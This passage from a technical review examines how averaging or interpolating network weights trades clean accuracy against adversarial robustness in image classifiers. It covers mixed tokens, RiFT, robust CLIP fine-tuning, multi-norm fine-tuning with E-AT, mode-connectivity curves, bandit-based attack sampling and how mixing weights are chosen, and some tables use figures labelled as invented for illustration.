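With mixed tokens, clean accuracy rises with each increase in β, and about 60% of the rise falls between β = 0.3 and β = 0.7. Robust accuracy starts at 52.19% with the adversarial token alone and declines smoothly to almost zero with the clean token alone, though Rebuffi and colleagues plot the values in between without listing them. In a wider search over combinations of the two tokens, the best compromises gave the adversarial token the larger share.

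The mix gains clean accuracy only by losing some robustness. Averaging the two modes' outputs gave a better trade-off than averaging their tokens, but took twice the computation. With the two modes weighted equally, for example, averaging outputs gave 83.24% clean accuracy and averaging tokens gave 81.49%.

Going slightly past either end of the line gave negligible gains. Clean accuracy rose to 83.81% at β = 1.05 and robust accuracy to 52.26% at β = −0.05, increases of about 25 and 35 images out of the 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set.

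Rebuffi and colleagues also tested the mixed tokens on natural variations of ImageNet. The best mix, at β = 0.9, averaged 61.23% over eight test sets, compared with 55.84% for the nominal network. Nearly all of this advantage came from training on both kinds of image, since clean mode without mixing averaged 61.18%. Mixing mattered more on individual test sets because the two modes have different strengths. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, accuracy was 39.8% in clean mode and 56.5% in robust mode. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are especially hard to classify, clean mode reached 38.4% and robust mode only 13.4%. An equal mix scored between the two modes on both sets.

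### What the shared weights contribute

Accuracy collapsed almost immediately when the independent networks were mixed. With a 10% share of the nominal network, the mix kept about 37% of the robust network's clean accuracy and 15% of its robust accuracy. At equal shares, clean accuracy was 0.14%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. This is an extreme case of the loss barrier between networks that share no training.

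Two modes of one network share nearly all their units, so mixing them can't cause the mismatch between units that spoils averages of independent networks. The mixed token can be quite unfamiliar to the network's layers, but they already work with either original token. The clean and adversarial tokens are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.14, so similarity between them doesn't explain why the mix works.

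The effect is not limited to tokens. Rebuffi and colleagues found equally smooth trade-offs when the two versions differed in their normalisation settings throughout the network, or in the 591,000 parameters that turn patches into tokens. But unlike the independent networks, the two modes shared almost all their weights and trained together, so the shared weights had to suit both from the start. The experiment therefore does not show whether a nominal and a robust model could be averaged if they started from one checkpoint and then trained separately. Rebuffi and colleagues describe the role of shared weights as an intuition that they cannot yet support with theory.

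### Changing one layer of a robust network

A network that is already robust is a natural shared checkpoint. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RiFT, which fine-tunes a single layer of an adversarially trained network on unmodified images, then mixes the layer's new weights with its original ones. The method relies on finding a layer that can change without much harm to robustness.

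To find it, Zhu and colleagues define the robust criticality of layer i as

max over Δ of R(θ + Δ) − R(θ), where Δ changes only layer i and ‖Δ‖ ≤ 0.1·‖θᵢ‖

R is the loss under attack, θ is the weights of the whole network, and θᵢ is the weights of layer i. The formula gives the largest increase in loss that a change to one layer can cause when the ℓ2 norm of the change is at most a tenth of the norm of that layer's weights. Scaling the limit to each layer's norm makes large and small layers comparable.

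An exact calculation would require finding the worst weights and the worst images together. Zhu and colleagues save time by attacking the training images once, with ten steps of PGD, and keeping the altered images fixed. They then freeze every layer but one and repeatedly move that layer's weights in the direction that raises the loss on those images, stopping if the change reaches the limit. They do this for each layer and choose the one for which the loss rises least. Because a real attacker would adapt the images to the new weights, this shortcut may underestimate the damage.

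The differences between layers are large. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the worst change to the least critical layer raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.9 points. The worst change to the most critical layer raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.0 points, nearly all the robustness the network had.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tune the chosen layer for ten epochs without holding it to the 10% limit, so the criticality score no longer guarantees anything about the loss of robustness. To limit that loss, they interpolate between the fine-tuned and original weights. They try different mixes and keep the one with the highest clean accuracy among those whose robust accuracy is at most 0.1 points below the original model's. The fine-tuned weights usually make up 0.6 to 0.9 of the mix.

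For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 81.46% to 83.44%, while robust accuracy under PGD barely changed, from 53.63% to 53.65%. Across three architectures, the average gain in clean accuracy was 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions rose by about as much.

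These gains close only part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues report that a WideResNet-34-10 with ordinary training reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while their adversarially trained one reached 87.41%. RiFT raised this to 87.89%, recovering about one-sixteenth of the difference.

Moving the robust weights a short way towards the fine-tuned ones improved both clean and robust accuracy. In the ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose by about 0.3 points before it began to fall. The final models hardly show this gain because the selection rule keeps raising clean accuracy until the extra robustness is gone. Zhu and colleagues argue that the early rise counts against the view of Tsipras and colleagues that accurate and robust classifiers rely on fundamentally different features. A rise of 0.3 points, or about 30 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, is weak evidence for this, especially as Zhu and colleagues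 used test accuracy to choose which checkpoints to mix. The toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues also concerns the best possible classifiers, so a network that has not reached its best can improve on both measures without contradicting it.

To check whether the choice of layer mattered, Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned other parts of the ResNet-18.

| Part fine-tuned | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
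|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46 | 53.63 |
| Least critical layer | 83.44 | 53.65 |
| Most critical layer | 83.36 | 52.48 |
| Last layer | 83.35 | 52.75 |
| All layers | 83.56 | 52.66 |

Every choice raised clean accuracy by about two points, but only the least critical layer kept robustness intact. The comparison is probably biased towards that layer. Its figures come from the selected mix, while the other three robust accuracies are well outside the 0.1-point limit, so Zhu and colleagues cannot have applied the same selection rule to them. Still, fine-tuning all the layers lowered robustness by only about one point, which is encouraging for mixing whole networks if the fine-tuning is as gentle as it was here.

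Fine-tuning several of the least critical layers together worked worse than fine-tuning one. With the two least critical layers, robust accuracy fell to 52.47% and clean accuracy did not improve. The scores measure each layer while the others stay fixed, so they do not capture the combined damage from changing two layers.

### Mixing CLIP with a robust copy of itself

CLIP can be used to test mixing across a whole image encoder. The original model has good clean accuracy on many datasets, and adversarial fine-tuning from the same checkpoint produces a more robust copy. WiSE-FT improved accuracy on natural variations in the same setting, but here the fine-tuned copy also has to withstand attacks.

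Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, used this kind of interpolation as a baseline for their training method, PMG-AFT. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on attacked images from Tiny-ImageNet and tested it on that dataset and 15 others not used in fine-tuning. They limited attacks to an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual budget for ImageNet. TeCoA, an earlier method, trains CLIP to match each attacked image with the text for its correct class.

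| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD (%) | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 60.0 | 17.4 | 1.7 |
| TeCoA | 47.0 | 27.0 | 10.3 |
| PMG-AFT | 55.7 | 32.0 | 17.9 |

TeCoA made CLIP more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by an average of 13 points over the 16 datasets, mainly on those outside the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting. They also found that adversarial fine-tuning moved the weights further from the original CLIP than ordinary fine-tuning did. The greater distance is a problem for interpolation, which becomes less predictable as the networks get further apart.

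PMG-AFT keeps the fine-tuned model's outputs, rather than its weights, close to CLIP's. It adds two penalties to TeCoA's classification loss on attacked images. The first penalises differences between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original CLIP's predictions on those images. The second penalises differences between the fine-tuned model's own predictions on attacked and unmodified images. Adding only the first penalty to TeCoA raised clean accuracy from 47.0% to 58.3% and robust accuracy from 27.0% to 28.4%. Adding both raised robust accuracy to about 32% but lost some of the regained clean accuracy.

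In Wang and colleagues' plot of average clean accuracy against average robust accuracy, PMG-AFT beat interpolation on both. They argue that interpolation only limits how far the weights move, whereas PMG-AFT trains for robustness directly. The argument is reasonable, but the comparison is not very thorough. Interpolation appears as a single point, although different mixing weights would trace a curve, and Wang and colleagues give neither the mixing weight nor the exact accuracies. The result therefore shows that one mix did worse than PMG-AFT, but gives little idea of how good the best mix would have been.

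Interpolation also takes much less compute. An epoch of PMG-AFT took 849 seconds, compared with 551 for TeCoA, and mixing a finished TeCoA model with CLIP takes no further training. A developer could also combine the two approaches by mixing the PMG-AFT model with the original CLIP.

Later work has mostly continued to seek better training methods. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) reports higher average robust accuracy than PMG-AFT, and higher clean accuracy on each of 15 datasets. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses richer class descriptions to generate training attacks. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) sorts the defences for CLIP into adversarial fine-tuning, learned prompts and methods that act at test time, with no separate category for mixing weights.

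*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) returned to equal mixes of fine-tuned and original CLIP models, but tested them on natural variation. Mixing improved every fine-tuning method it was tried with on DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches and other styles of image. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs, the fine-tuned models did better without it. Mixing helped only on DomainNet because the original CLIP is already strong there and weak on iWildCam. CLIP is also weak under attack, with a robust accuracy of 1.7% under AutoAttack, so mixing in its original weights can help to restore clean accuracy but adds almost no robustness.

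## Mixing models trained against different attacks: 2021 to 2025

Two networks trained against different attacks can each contribute some robustness to their mix, which the original CLIP could not. Croce and Hein, in work that first circulated in 2021, showed that a robust network needs only one to three epochs of fine-tuning to become robust in a different norm, or in several norms at once. Before that, producing such a pair from one checkpoint had seemed to require a long run of adversarial training for each network.

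### Moving robustness from one norm to another

Croce and Hein started from one of the CIFAR-10 networks then most robust to ℓ∞ attacks, a very large WideResNet-70-16. They fine-tuned one copy against ℓ2 attacks and another against ℓ1 attacks, for three epochs each.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ robust accuracy (%) | ℓ2 robust accuracy (%) | ℓ1 robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ model | 90.7 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
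| Copy fine-tuned against ℓ2 | 92.8 | 47.4 | 80.0 | 34.0 |
| Copy fine-tuned against ℓ1 | 92.4 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 |

The ℓ1 copy's 70.2% was 9.9 points above the previous best published ℓ1 result, though that result came from a smaller network trained on less data. The ℓ2 copy came within two points of a network with the same architecture that had trained against ℓ2 attacks from the start. But the copies lost much of the original network's robustness. The ℓ1 copy lost nearly half of its ℓ∞ robustness, so the developer now has one network that resists ℓ∞ attacks well and another that resists ℓ1 attacks well, but none that resists both well.

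Short fine-tuning works well only if the starting network is already robust. Croce and Hein fine-tuned two ResNet-18 networks for three epochs against several norms at once. The one that started from an ℓ∞ model reached 82.3% clean accuracy and 41.2% union accuracy. The one that started from a nominal model lost almost 28 points of clean accuracy, ending at 66.6%, and reached 29.8% union accuracy. After 15 epochs it was still behind, with 76.0% clean and 40.0% union accuracy, compared with 84.6% and 43.2% for the network that started from the ℓ∞ model. A robust network is therefore a better shared checkpoint for mixing several defences.

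### Why two norms can protect against a third

For robustness in several norms, Croce and Hein proposed extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), which uses ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks but no ℓ2 attacks. Each batch of images faces only one attack, so an epoch costs about as much as ordinary adversarial training. E-AT draws the attack at random, with probabilities that depend on how often the network currently fails:

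probability of ℓ1 = e₁ / (e₁ + e∞)

Here e₁ and e∞ are recent error rates under the two attacks. If the network fails on 60% of images under ℓ1 and on 40% under ℓ∞, E-AT uses ℓ1 for 60% of the batches.

A linear classifier shows why ℓ2 attacks may be unnecessary in training. Suppose the classifier multiplies each colour value by a coefficient, adds up the results, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. Let a be the list of coefficients and m the distance of the total from zero. An ℓ∞ attacker shifts every value in the harmful direction and moves the total by up to ε∞·‖a‖₁. An ℓ1 attacker does best to spend its whole budget on the value with the largest coefficient, which moves the total by ε₁·‖a‖∞. An ℓ2 attacker can move it by ε₂·‖a‖₂. If the first two attackers fail, then

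‖a‖₁ < m/ε∞ and ‖a‖∞ < m/ε₁

A sum of squares is never more than the largest entry times the sum of the entries, so ‖a‖₂² ≤ ‖a‖₁·‖a‖∞, and therefore

‖a‖₂ < m/√(ε₁·ε∞)

An ℓ2 attack must then also fail if its budget is at most √(ε₁·ε∞). With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, this limit is about 0.61, which is above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On ImageNet, with budgets of 255 and 4/255, the limit is 2.

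Croce and Hein derive almost the same limit geometrically. A linear classifier that withstands two changes to an image also withstands any average of them, so one that is robust to ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks also withstands many changes that neither attacker could make alone. Without these averages, robustness to the two attacks would extend only to ℓ2 changes of size up to about 0.22.

Deep networks are not linear, so Croce and Hein only conjecture that the argument holds approximately for them. Two of their experiments support this conjecture. In the first, they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with several pairs of budgets, from ε∞ = 16/255 and ε₁ = 6 to ε∞ = 4/255 and ε₁ = 24, keeping ε₁·ε∞ constant. The resulting networks had similar ℓ2 robustness. In the second, they found that the ℓ2 attack almost never caused the highest loss during MAX training, which uses the most harmful of the three attacks on each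 image.

Croce and Hein compared joint-training methods on a ResNet-18, where E-AT matched MAX's union accuracy of 42.2% and took 160 seconds per epoch instead of 466. Three epochs of E-AT raised the union accuracy of the WideResNet-70-16 from 8.1% to 51.2%. On ImageNet, one epoch raised the union accuracy of XCiT-S, a small vision transformer, from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%.

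Sampling one attack at a time takes less compute but may slightly lower union accuracy. *RAMP* (2024), which proposes another joint-training method, points out that methods that sample this way do not always train on the strongest attack. When Croce and Hein trained a WideResNet-28-10 from random weights, MAX reached 47.4% union accuracy and E-AT 46.4%.

### Averaging the fine-tuned copies

Croce and colleagues combined this kind of fine-tuning with weight averaging. They trained one network against attacks in a single norm, fine-tuned copies of it against attacks in the other norms, and averaged the weights.

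| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | WideResNet-28-10 | ViT-B16 and ResNet-50 |
| Starting network | Robust to ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 | Robust to ℓ∞ |
| Fine-tuning of each copy | 10 epochs | ⅓, 1 or 3 epochs |
| ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets | 8/255, 128/255, 12 | 4/255, 4, 255 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Croce and colleagues tested mixes of three CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 test images, strengthening their usual attack from 40 steps to 100 and using five random restarts.

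The most demanding pair consists of an ℓ∞ model and its copy fine-tuned against ℓ1:

θ = w·θ∞ + (1 − w)·θ∞→1

At w = 1 the network is the original ℓ∞ model. As w decreases, ℓ∞ robust accuracy falls gradually and ℓ1 robust accuracy rises, with no sudden collapse in between, even though the two networks were trained on different losses. Mixes of other pairs behaved just as smoothly, including pairs that started from an ℓ2 or ℓ1 model. On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues could also mix the ℓ2 and ℓ1 copies without including the original network.

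They also mixed the robust ViT-B16 with a copy fine-tuned on unmodified images. As that copy's share grew, clean accuracy rose smoothly from about 77% to about 81%, while ℓ∞ robust accuracy fell from nearly 60% to roughly 10%. By contrast, performance had collapsed when Rebuffi and colleagues mixed an independently trained pair. A clean and a robust network can therefore be mixed if they start from the same robust checkpoint, even if they train separately afterwards, but each gain in clean accuracy still reduces robustness.

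Longer fine-tuning generally improved the mixes on ImageNet, because it made each copy better at resisting the attack it was trained against. Copies fine-tuned for three epochs evidently stayed close enough to the original model for averaging to work. It is unclear how much longer fine-tuning could last before averaging failed.

For similar norms, some mixes were more robust than both of the networks they combined. When the ℓ∞ model was averaged with its ℓ2 fine-tuned copy on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ robust accuracy was highest at w = 0.9, with 90% of the weight on the ℓ∞ model. This mix was more robust to ℓ∞ attacks than the ℓ∞ model alone. On ImageNet, the best value of w was above 1, outside the range of ordinary averages.

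Under the quadratic approximation for losses along a line, such gains are possible when the two networks' losses are not too far apart. ℓ2 attacks are intermediate between ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and a network trained against one extreme usually already has some robustness to ℓ2. For instance, the WideResNet-70-16 in Croce and Hein's experiment withstood ℓ2 attacks on 66.9% of images before any ℓ2 training, but ℓ1 attacks on only 8.1%. It is less clear that training against a second norm itself helps. The ℓ2 copy had trained for ten more epochs, and averaging checkpoints often improves a network even when they share a training objective. Separating the two explanations would require mixing the ℓ∞ model with a copy fine-tuned for ten more epochs against ℓ∞ attacks, a comparison that Croce and colleagues do not report.

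### Three networks and the gap to joint training

For mixes of three networks, Croce and colleagues varied each mixing weight in steps of 0.2, which gives 21 combinations. The robust accuracies again changed smoothly, whichever norm the starting network was trained against. One of the mixes had the highest ℓ2 robust accuracy, above that of the network fine-tuned against ℓ2.

The highest union accuracy came from mixing the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 networks without the ℓ2 network. One would expect this from the argument for E-AT on CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 budget is about 0.5. Croce and colleagues found similar patterns on ImageNet, although their ℓ2 budget of 4 is twice the largest budget that the linear argument covers there.

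Joint training with MAX still protected the CIFAR-10 network better, with a union accuracy of 47.2% compared with 42.0% for the mix. The difference probably comes from combining ℓ∞ with ℓ1. In experiments with two norms, networks trained with MAX or with SAT, which picks one attack at random for each batch, did better than the mixes for that pair. The mixes did about as well as joint training for ℓ2 with ℓ∞ and for ℓ2 with ℓ1.

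A small example, purely for illustration, shows how averaging can miss a good compromise. Imagine a network with only two weights, x and y, and a quadratic loss for each of two attacks:

L₁ = ½·(x² + 9y²)

L₂ = ½·(9(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²)

The first loss has its minimum at (0, 0) and rises much faster when y changes. The second has its minimum at (1, 1) and rises much faster when x changes.

| Network | Weights (x, y) | Loss under attack 1 | Loss under attack 2 |
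|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against attack 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| Trained against attack 2 | (1, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| Equal mix | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Joint training | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The equal mix is much better than either specialist. Its loss of 1.25 is half the average of the specialists' losses, and no other mixing weight gives a lower loss under the worse of the two attacks. Joint training still does almost three times better. It sets x close to 1, because attack 2 is sensitive to x, and y close to 0, because attack 1 is sensitive to y. A single mixing weight moves x and y together, so every mix lies on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

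If both losses had the same curvatures, joint training with equal importance for the two attacks would end at the midpoint, so averaging would lose nothing. The size of the shortfall therefore depends on how differently the two losses respond to changes in each weight. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 losses probably differ more than losses for neighbouring norms, which fits the results. But Croce and colleagues did not measure these curvatures, and real losses are not quadratic over long distances, so the example suggests a possible cause of the 5.2-point gap but cannot be used to estimate its size.

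### What each approach costs

Mixing saves time when a developer wants to try several balances between defences, because it needs no further training. On Croce and Hein's hardware, one E-AT run on the WideResNet-70-16 with extra training data takes three epochs of more than 10,000 seconds each, or over eight hours in total. Retraining for ten balances would take more than three days.

Mixing is harder to justify when only one balance is needed. The best CIFAR-10 mix uses the original ℓ∞ model and one copy fine-tuned for ten epochs. Ten epochs of E-AT from the same model would take about as much compute, and E-AT came within a point of MAX when each was used to train a WideResNet-28-10 from random weights. Croce and colleagues compared their mixes with MAX and SAT but not with E-AT. Based on the available figures, a developer who knows the desired balance in advance would probably get a more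 robust network from E-AT than from a mix.

Croce and colleagues also argue that mixing suits defenders who learn of new attacks over time. They can fine-tune a copy against each new attack and add it to the mix, without retraining against the old ones. This is plausible, but the experiments include only nominal networks and networks robust in one of the three norms. Each new copy must start from the shared checkpoint, so the developer has to keep it. The advantage over joint training is also smaller than it was before E-AT, because updating a jointly trained network may also take only a few epochs.

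Results from Croce and Hein suggest that training jointly on several norms also gives some protection against attacks outside those norms. They tested WideResNet-28-10 networks on eight attacks that none of the networks had trained against, including small patches, altered image borders, artificial fog and snow, and JPEG distortions. The network trained with E-AT withstood all eight on 15.9% of images and the one trained with MAX on 15.3%, compared with 8.6% for the best network trained in a single norm. These figures are all low, and it is not known whether a mix of specialists would have the same benefit.

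Mixing may preserve clean accuracy slightly better than joint fine-tuning, though the evidence is incomplete. On ImageNet, joint fine-tuning on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 lowered the ViT-B16's clean accuracy from 76.9% to 72.1% with MAX and to 73.8% with SAT. The three-network mixes had clean accuracies of about 73% to 77%. Mixes with more ℓ1 robustness tend to be near the lower end of that range, so a fair comparison would need mixes with the same union accuracy as the jointly trained networks.

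### Joining two defences with a trained curve

Another group of methods keeps two specialised networks but replaces the straight line between them with a curve. In *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Li and Liu (2023) started with two PreResNet110 networks for CIFAR-10, each trained for 150 epochs, one against ℓ∞ attacks and the other against ℓ2 attacks. They joined them with the same kind of curve as Zhao and colleagues, whose shape is determined by a third set of weights, C.

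When they trained C on unmodified images for 50 epochs, they found the same robustness barrier as Zhao and colleagues, and the networks along the curve had low robust accuracy under both attacks. They then trained C on attacked images, using MSD with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 steps, and some networks along the curve resisted both attacks.

*Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (Wang, Li and Hero, 2024) reduced the computation the method needs by adopting the fine-tuning step. Its method, ERMC, trains an ℓ∞ model for 150 epochs, fine-tunes a copy against ℓ1 for 10, and then trains a curve between the two models for 50 epochs against both attacks. It then picks the point on the curve where the lower of the two robust accuracies is highest. It can also pick several points and average the networks' outputs.

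| Method on CIFAR-10 | Networks run at test time | Clean accuracy (%) | Union accuracy, PGD (%) | Lowest AutoAttack accuracy in any norm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 1 | 81.35 | 38.35 | 37.87 |
| E-AT | 1 | 79.30 | 41.08 | 41.41 |
| ERMC | 1 | 82.66 | 41.94 | 43.97 |
| ERMC | 3 | 79.61 | 45.27 | 42.88 |
| ERMC | 5 | 79.41 | 51.41 | 49.33 |

With one network, ERMC's union accuracy was slightly higher than E-AT's, and its clean accuracy was 3.4 points higher. The large gains came from running five networks, which developers who choose weight mixing usually want to avoid. The results in the table are not directly comparable with those of Croce and colleagues, because the ℓ2 budget here is 1, about twice the usual one.

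These figures may also be unreliable. Wang, Li and Hero report a union accuracy of 21.85% for the ordinary ℓ∞ model but only 16.61% accuracy under the ℓ1 attack. Union accuracy can never exceed accuracy under any one of its attacks, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong or come from a different test. Union accuracies based on plain PGD can also be too high. Maini and colleagues reported 47.0% for MSD, but Croce and Hein measured 41.4% when they ran stronger attacks on the same published network.

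ERMC comes close to comparing mixing with joint training directly, but it does not settle which is better. At the middle of the curve, the network is a weighted average in which half the weight goes to C, which was trained against both attacks at once. The result suggests that joint training can improve on two specialised networks when it starts from them, but it does not show how well a plain average of the two would have done. Few comparisons of plain mixing with up-to-date joint training seem to have appeared since 2023.

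### Joint training on 21 attacks

Meanwhile, joint training has expanded well beyond three norms. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) train on 21 attacks in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*. Three are the usual norm-bounded attacks. The other 18, which they call semantic attacks, mostly imitate visible changes such as fog, blur, JPEG artefacts and kaleidoscope patterns.

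Running every attack on every batch would take about 20 times as long as running one, so calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS) chooses one attack per batch. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the available turns between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that still need testing.

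CAS calculates a reward R for each attack from two quantities. One is how quickly the loss under that attack has recently fallen when the network trained on it. The other is an estimate of how training on it has changed the losses under the other attacks. The method then gives each attack the score

exp(α·R) + √(2·log N / n)

where N is the number of choices so far and n is how often CAS has chosen this attack. The exponential favours attacks that have helped, and α, set to 10 in the main experiments, controls how strongly. The square root favours attacks that CAS has rarely tried. Attacks with higher scores, or with greater importance to the developer, have a higher chance of selection.

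Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an ℓ∞-robust ResNet-18 for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 with CAS and five other methods. Two of the five are fixed order, which cycles through the attacks, and PCGrad, which computes the gradient for every attack and removes the parts that conflict. The training times are averages over CIFAR-10 and two other datasets.

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Average robust accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
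|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.90 | 33.51 | 0 |
| E-AT | 83.56 | 51.50 | 2,391 |
| SAT | 84.62 | 51.41 | 2,387 |
| Fixed order | 82.92 | 51.23 | 2,375 |
| Averaging | 84.56 | 51.46 | 47,241 |
| PCGrad | 84.44 | 52.07 | 47,824 |
| CAS | 85.26 | 51.79 | 2,408 |

CAS had the highest clean accuracy on all three datasets and nearly matched PCGrad's robustness in a twentieth of the time. But the bandit contributed little to robustness on CIFAR-10, where CAS beat purely random selection by only 0.4 points, about as much as its results varied between runs. Sampling a single attack per batch still works with 21 attacks, which may be the more useful finding.

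The robust accuracies are weighted averages, with half the weight on the three norm-bounded attacks, so union accuracy over all 21 attacks would be lower.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the ℓ∞ model for three epochs against individual attacks and measured how its robustness to the others changed. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-bounded ones. The total loss across all the pairs they measured was greater than the total gain.

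They attribute this to parameter drift, meaning that fine-tuning moves the weights too far from a region that suits the earlier attacks. For two attacks, they estimate that a move of length s changes the average loss by at most about

−g·s·cos ψ + ½·λ·s²

The steepness of the average loss at the starting weights is g, and its largest curvature is λ. The angle between the direction that lowers the average loss fastest and the direction that lowers the new attack's loss fastest is ψ. Under this approximation, the average loss is sure to fall if s is less than 2g·cos ψ/λ. A longer move may raise it because the curvature term grows with the square of the distance.

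This analysis suggests that a developer could fine-tune against a new attack without worrying much about overshooting, then use the mixing weight to go part of the way back. Wang and colleagues did not test this use of mixing. Suppose, for illustration, that g is 1, cos ψ is 0.5 and λ is 2, which makes the safe distance 0.5. If fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.6, the average loss could rise by as much as 0.06 under the estimate. An equal mix of the weights before and after fine-tuning has moved by only 0.3, and by the same estimate its average loss falls by at least 0.06.

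## How the mixing weights are chosen: 2023 to 2025

The best mixing weight depends on how success is measured. The table below illustrates this with invented figures for mixes of an ℓ∞ model and a copy of it fine-tuned against ℓ1 attacks, where w is the share of the ℓ∞ model.

| w | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ robust accuracy (%) | ℓ1 robust accuracy (%) | Average of the two (%) | Union accuracy (%) |
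|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 30 | 62 | 46 | 29 |
| 0.25 | 90 | 38 | 58 | 48 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 44 | 49 | 46.5 | 41 |
| 0.75 | 87 | 50 | 32 | 41 | 31 |
| 1 | 86 | 54 | 12 | 33 | 12 |

A developer picks w = 0.25 for the highest average robust accuracy, w = 0.5 for the highest union accuracy, or w = 0.75 if they expect mostly ℓ∞ attacks and need a clean accuracy of at least 87%. For RiFT, Zhu and colleagues instead set a minimum for robust accuracy and maximised clean accuracy.

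The best choice also depends on how common attacks are. If a share q of inputs comes from attackers who can use either attack, overall accuracy is

(1 − q)·clean accuracy + q·union accuracy

With the invented figures, w = 0 is best when attacks make up less than 12.5% of inputs, w = 0.25 is best from there to about 29%, and w = 0.5 is best above that. A service that rarely faces attackers should therefore use one of the less robust mixes, unless a successful attack does much more damage than an ordinary mistake.

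### Searching a grid of mixes

Croce and colleagues tested how well a simple search finds good weights for natural changes in images, with no attacker involved. They mixed four versions of ViT-B16: the ℓ∞ model and three copies of it, one fine-tuned against ℓ2 attacks, one against ℓ1 attacks and one on unmodified images. Each weight could range from −0.4 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2, and the four had to sum to 1. They report 460 mixes, though these limits allow 480.

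They ran the search on ImageNet and seven variants of it, including sketches, artistic renderings, corrupted images and especially difficult photographs. Images in another variant, Conflict Stimuli, combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and the correct answer is the shape. For each dataset, they compared the mixes on 1,000 labelled images, or all 1,280 for Conflict Stimuli, and then tested the best mix on the whole dataset.

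| Method | Networks run per image | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A, difficult photographs (%) | Conflict Stimuli (%) | Mean of all eight datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal training | 1 | 82.64 | 28.03 | 30.47 | 55.84 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 1 | 76.88 | 12.35 | 59.45 | 56.09 |
| AdvProp | 1 | 83.39 | 34.81 | 38.98 | 60.14 |
| Output ensemble of the four models | 4 | 81.31 | 23.13 | 56.02 | 60.02 |
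| One mix for every dataset | 1 | 82.49 | 34.31 | 38.52 | 59.46 |
| A separate mix for each dataset | 1 | 82.29 | 38.27 | 67.03 | 64.24 |

The single mix came within 0.6 points of the output ensemble with a quarter of the computation. It also came close to AdvProp, which trains one network on clean and attacked images together, with separate normalisation layers for each. The mixed tokens of Rebuffi and colleagues, also trained jointly on both kinds of image, did slightly better still, at 61.23%. Joint training therefore seems to have a small advantage here.

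The 64.24% is the average accuracy of eight different mixes, each tested only on the dataset it was meant for. Croce and colleagues knew which dataset they were testing, but to reach this figure in practice, a system would have to identify the kind of image it had received and load the matching weights. Some later adapter methods set the proportions for each input.

Croce and colleagues list five single networks trained in other ways. For a fairer comparison, the best of these can be picked for each dataset, as was done with the mixes. This gives a mean of 63.5%, only 0.7 points below the separate mixes. The whole advantage comes from Conflict Stimuli, where the best mix beat the closest single network by 7.6 points. On the other seven datasets, the mixes were about 0.3 points behind on average. The Conflict Stimuli result is probably a little too high, because the search used the same images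 as the final test.

Mixing has a clearer advantage when a developer has only a nominal and an ℓ∞-robust network. Using the better network for each dataset gives a mean of 61.1%, about three percentage points lower than the separate mixes.

### How many labelled images the search needs

Croce and colleagues also repeated the search with fewer images. They set aside 500 images for testing, drew a random sample of between 10 and 500 from the others, and picked the mix that did best on that sample. After 50 repetitions at each sample size, they found that about 100 images were enough to pick a good mix reliably.

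An accuracy measured on 100 images can easily be off by five points, but every mix is tested on the same images, so an unusually hard sample lowers all the scores together. Many mixes are also almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. When Croce and colleagues used the second-best mix for each dataset, the mean fell only from 64.24% to 64.16%.

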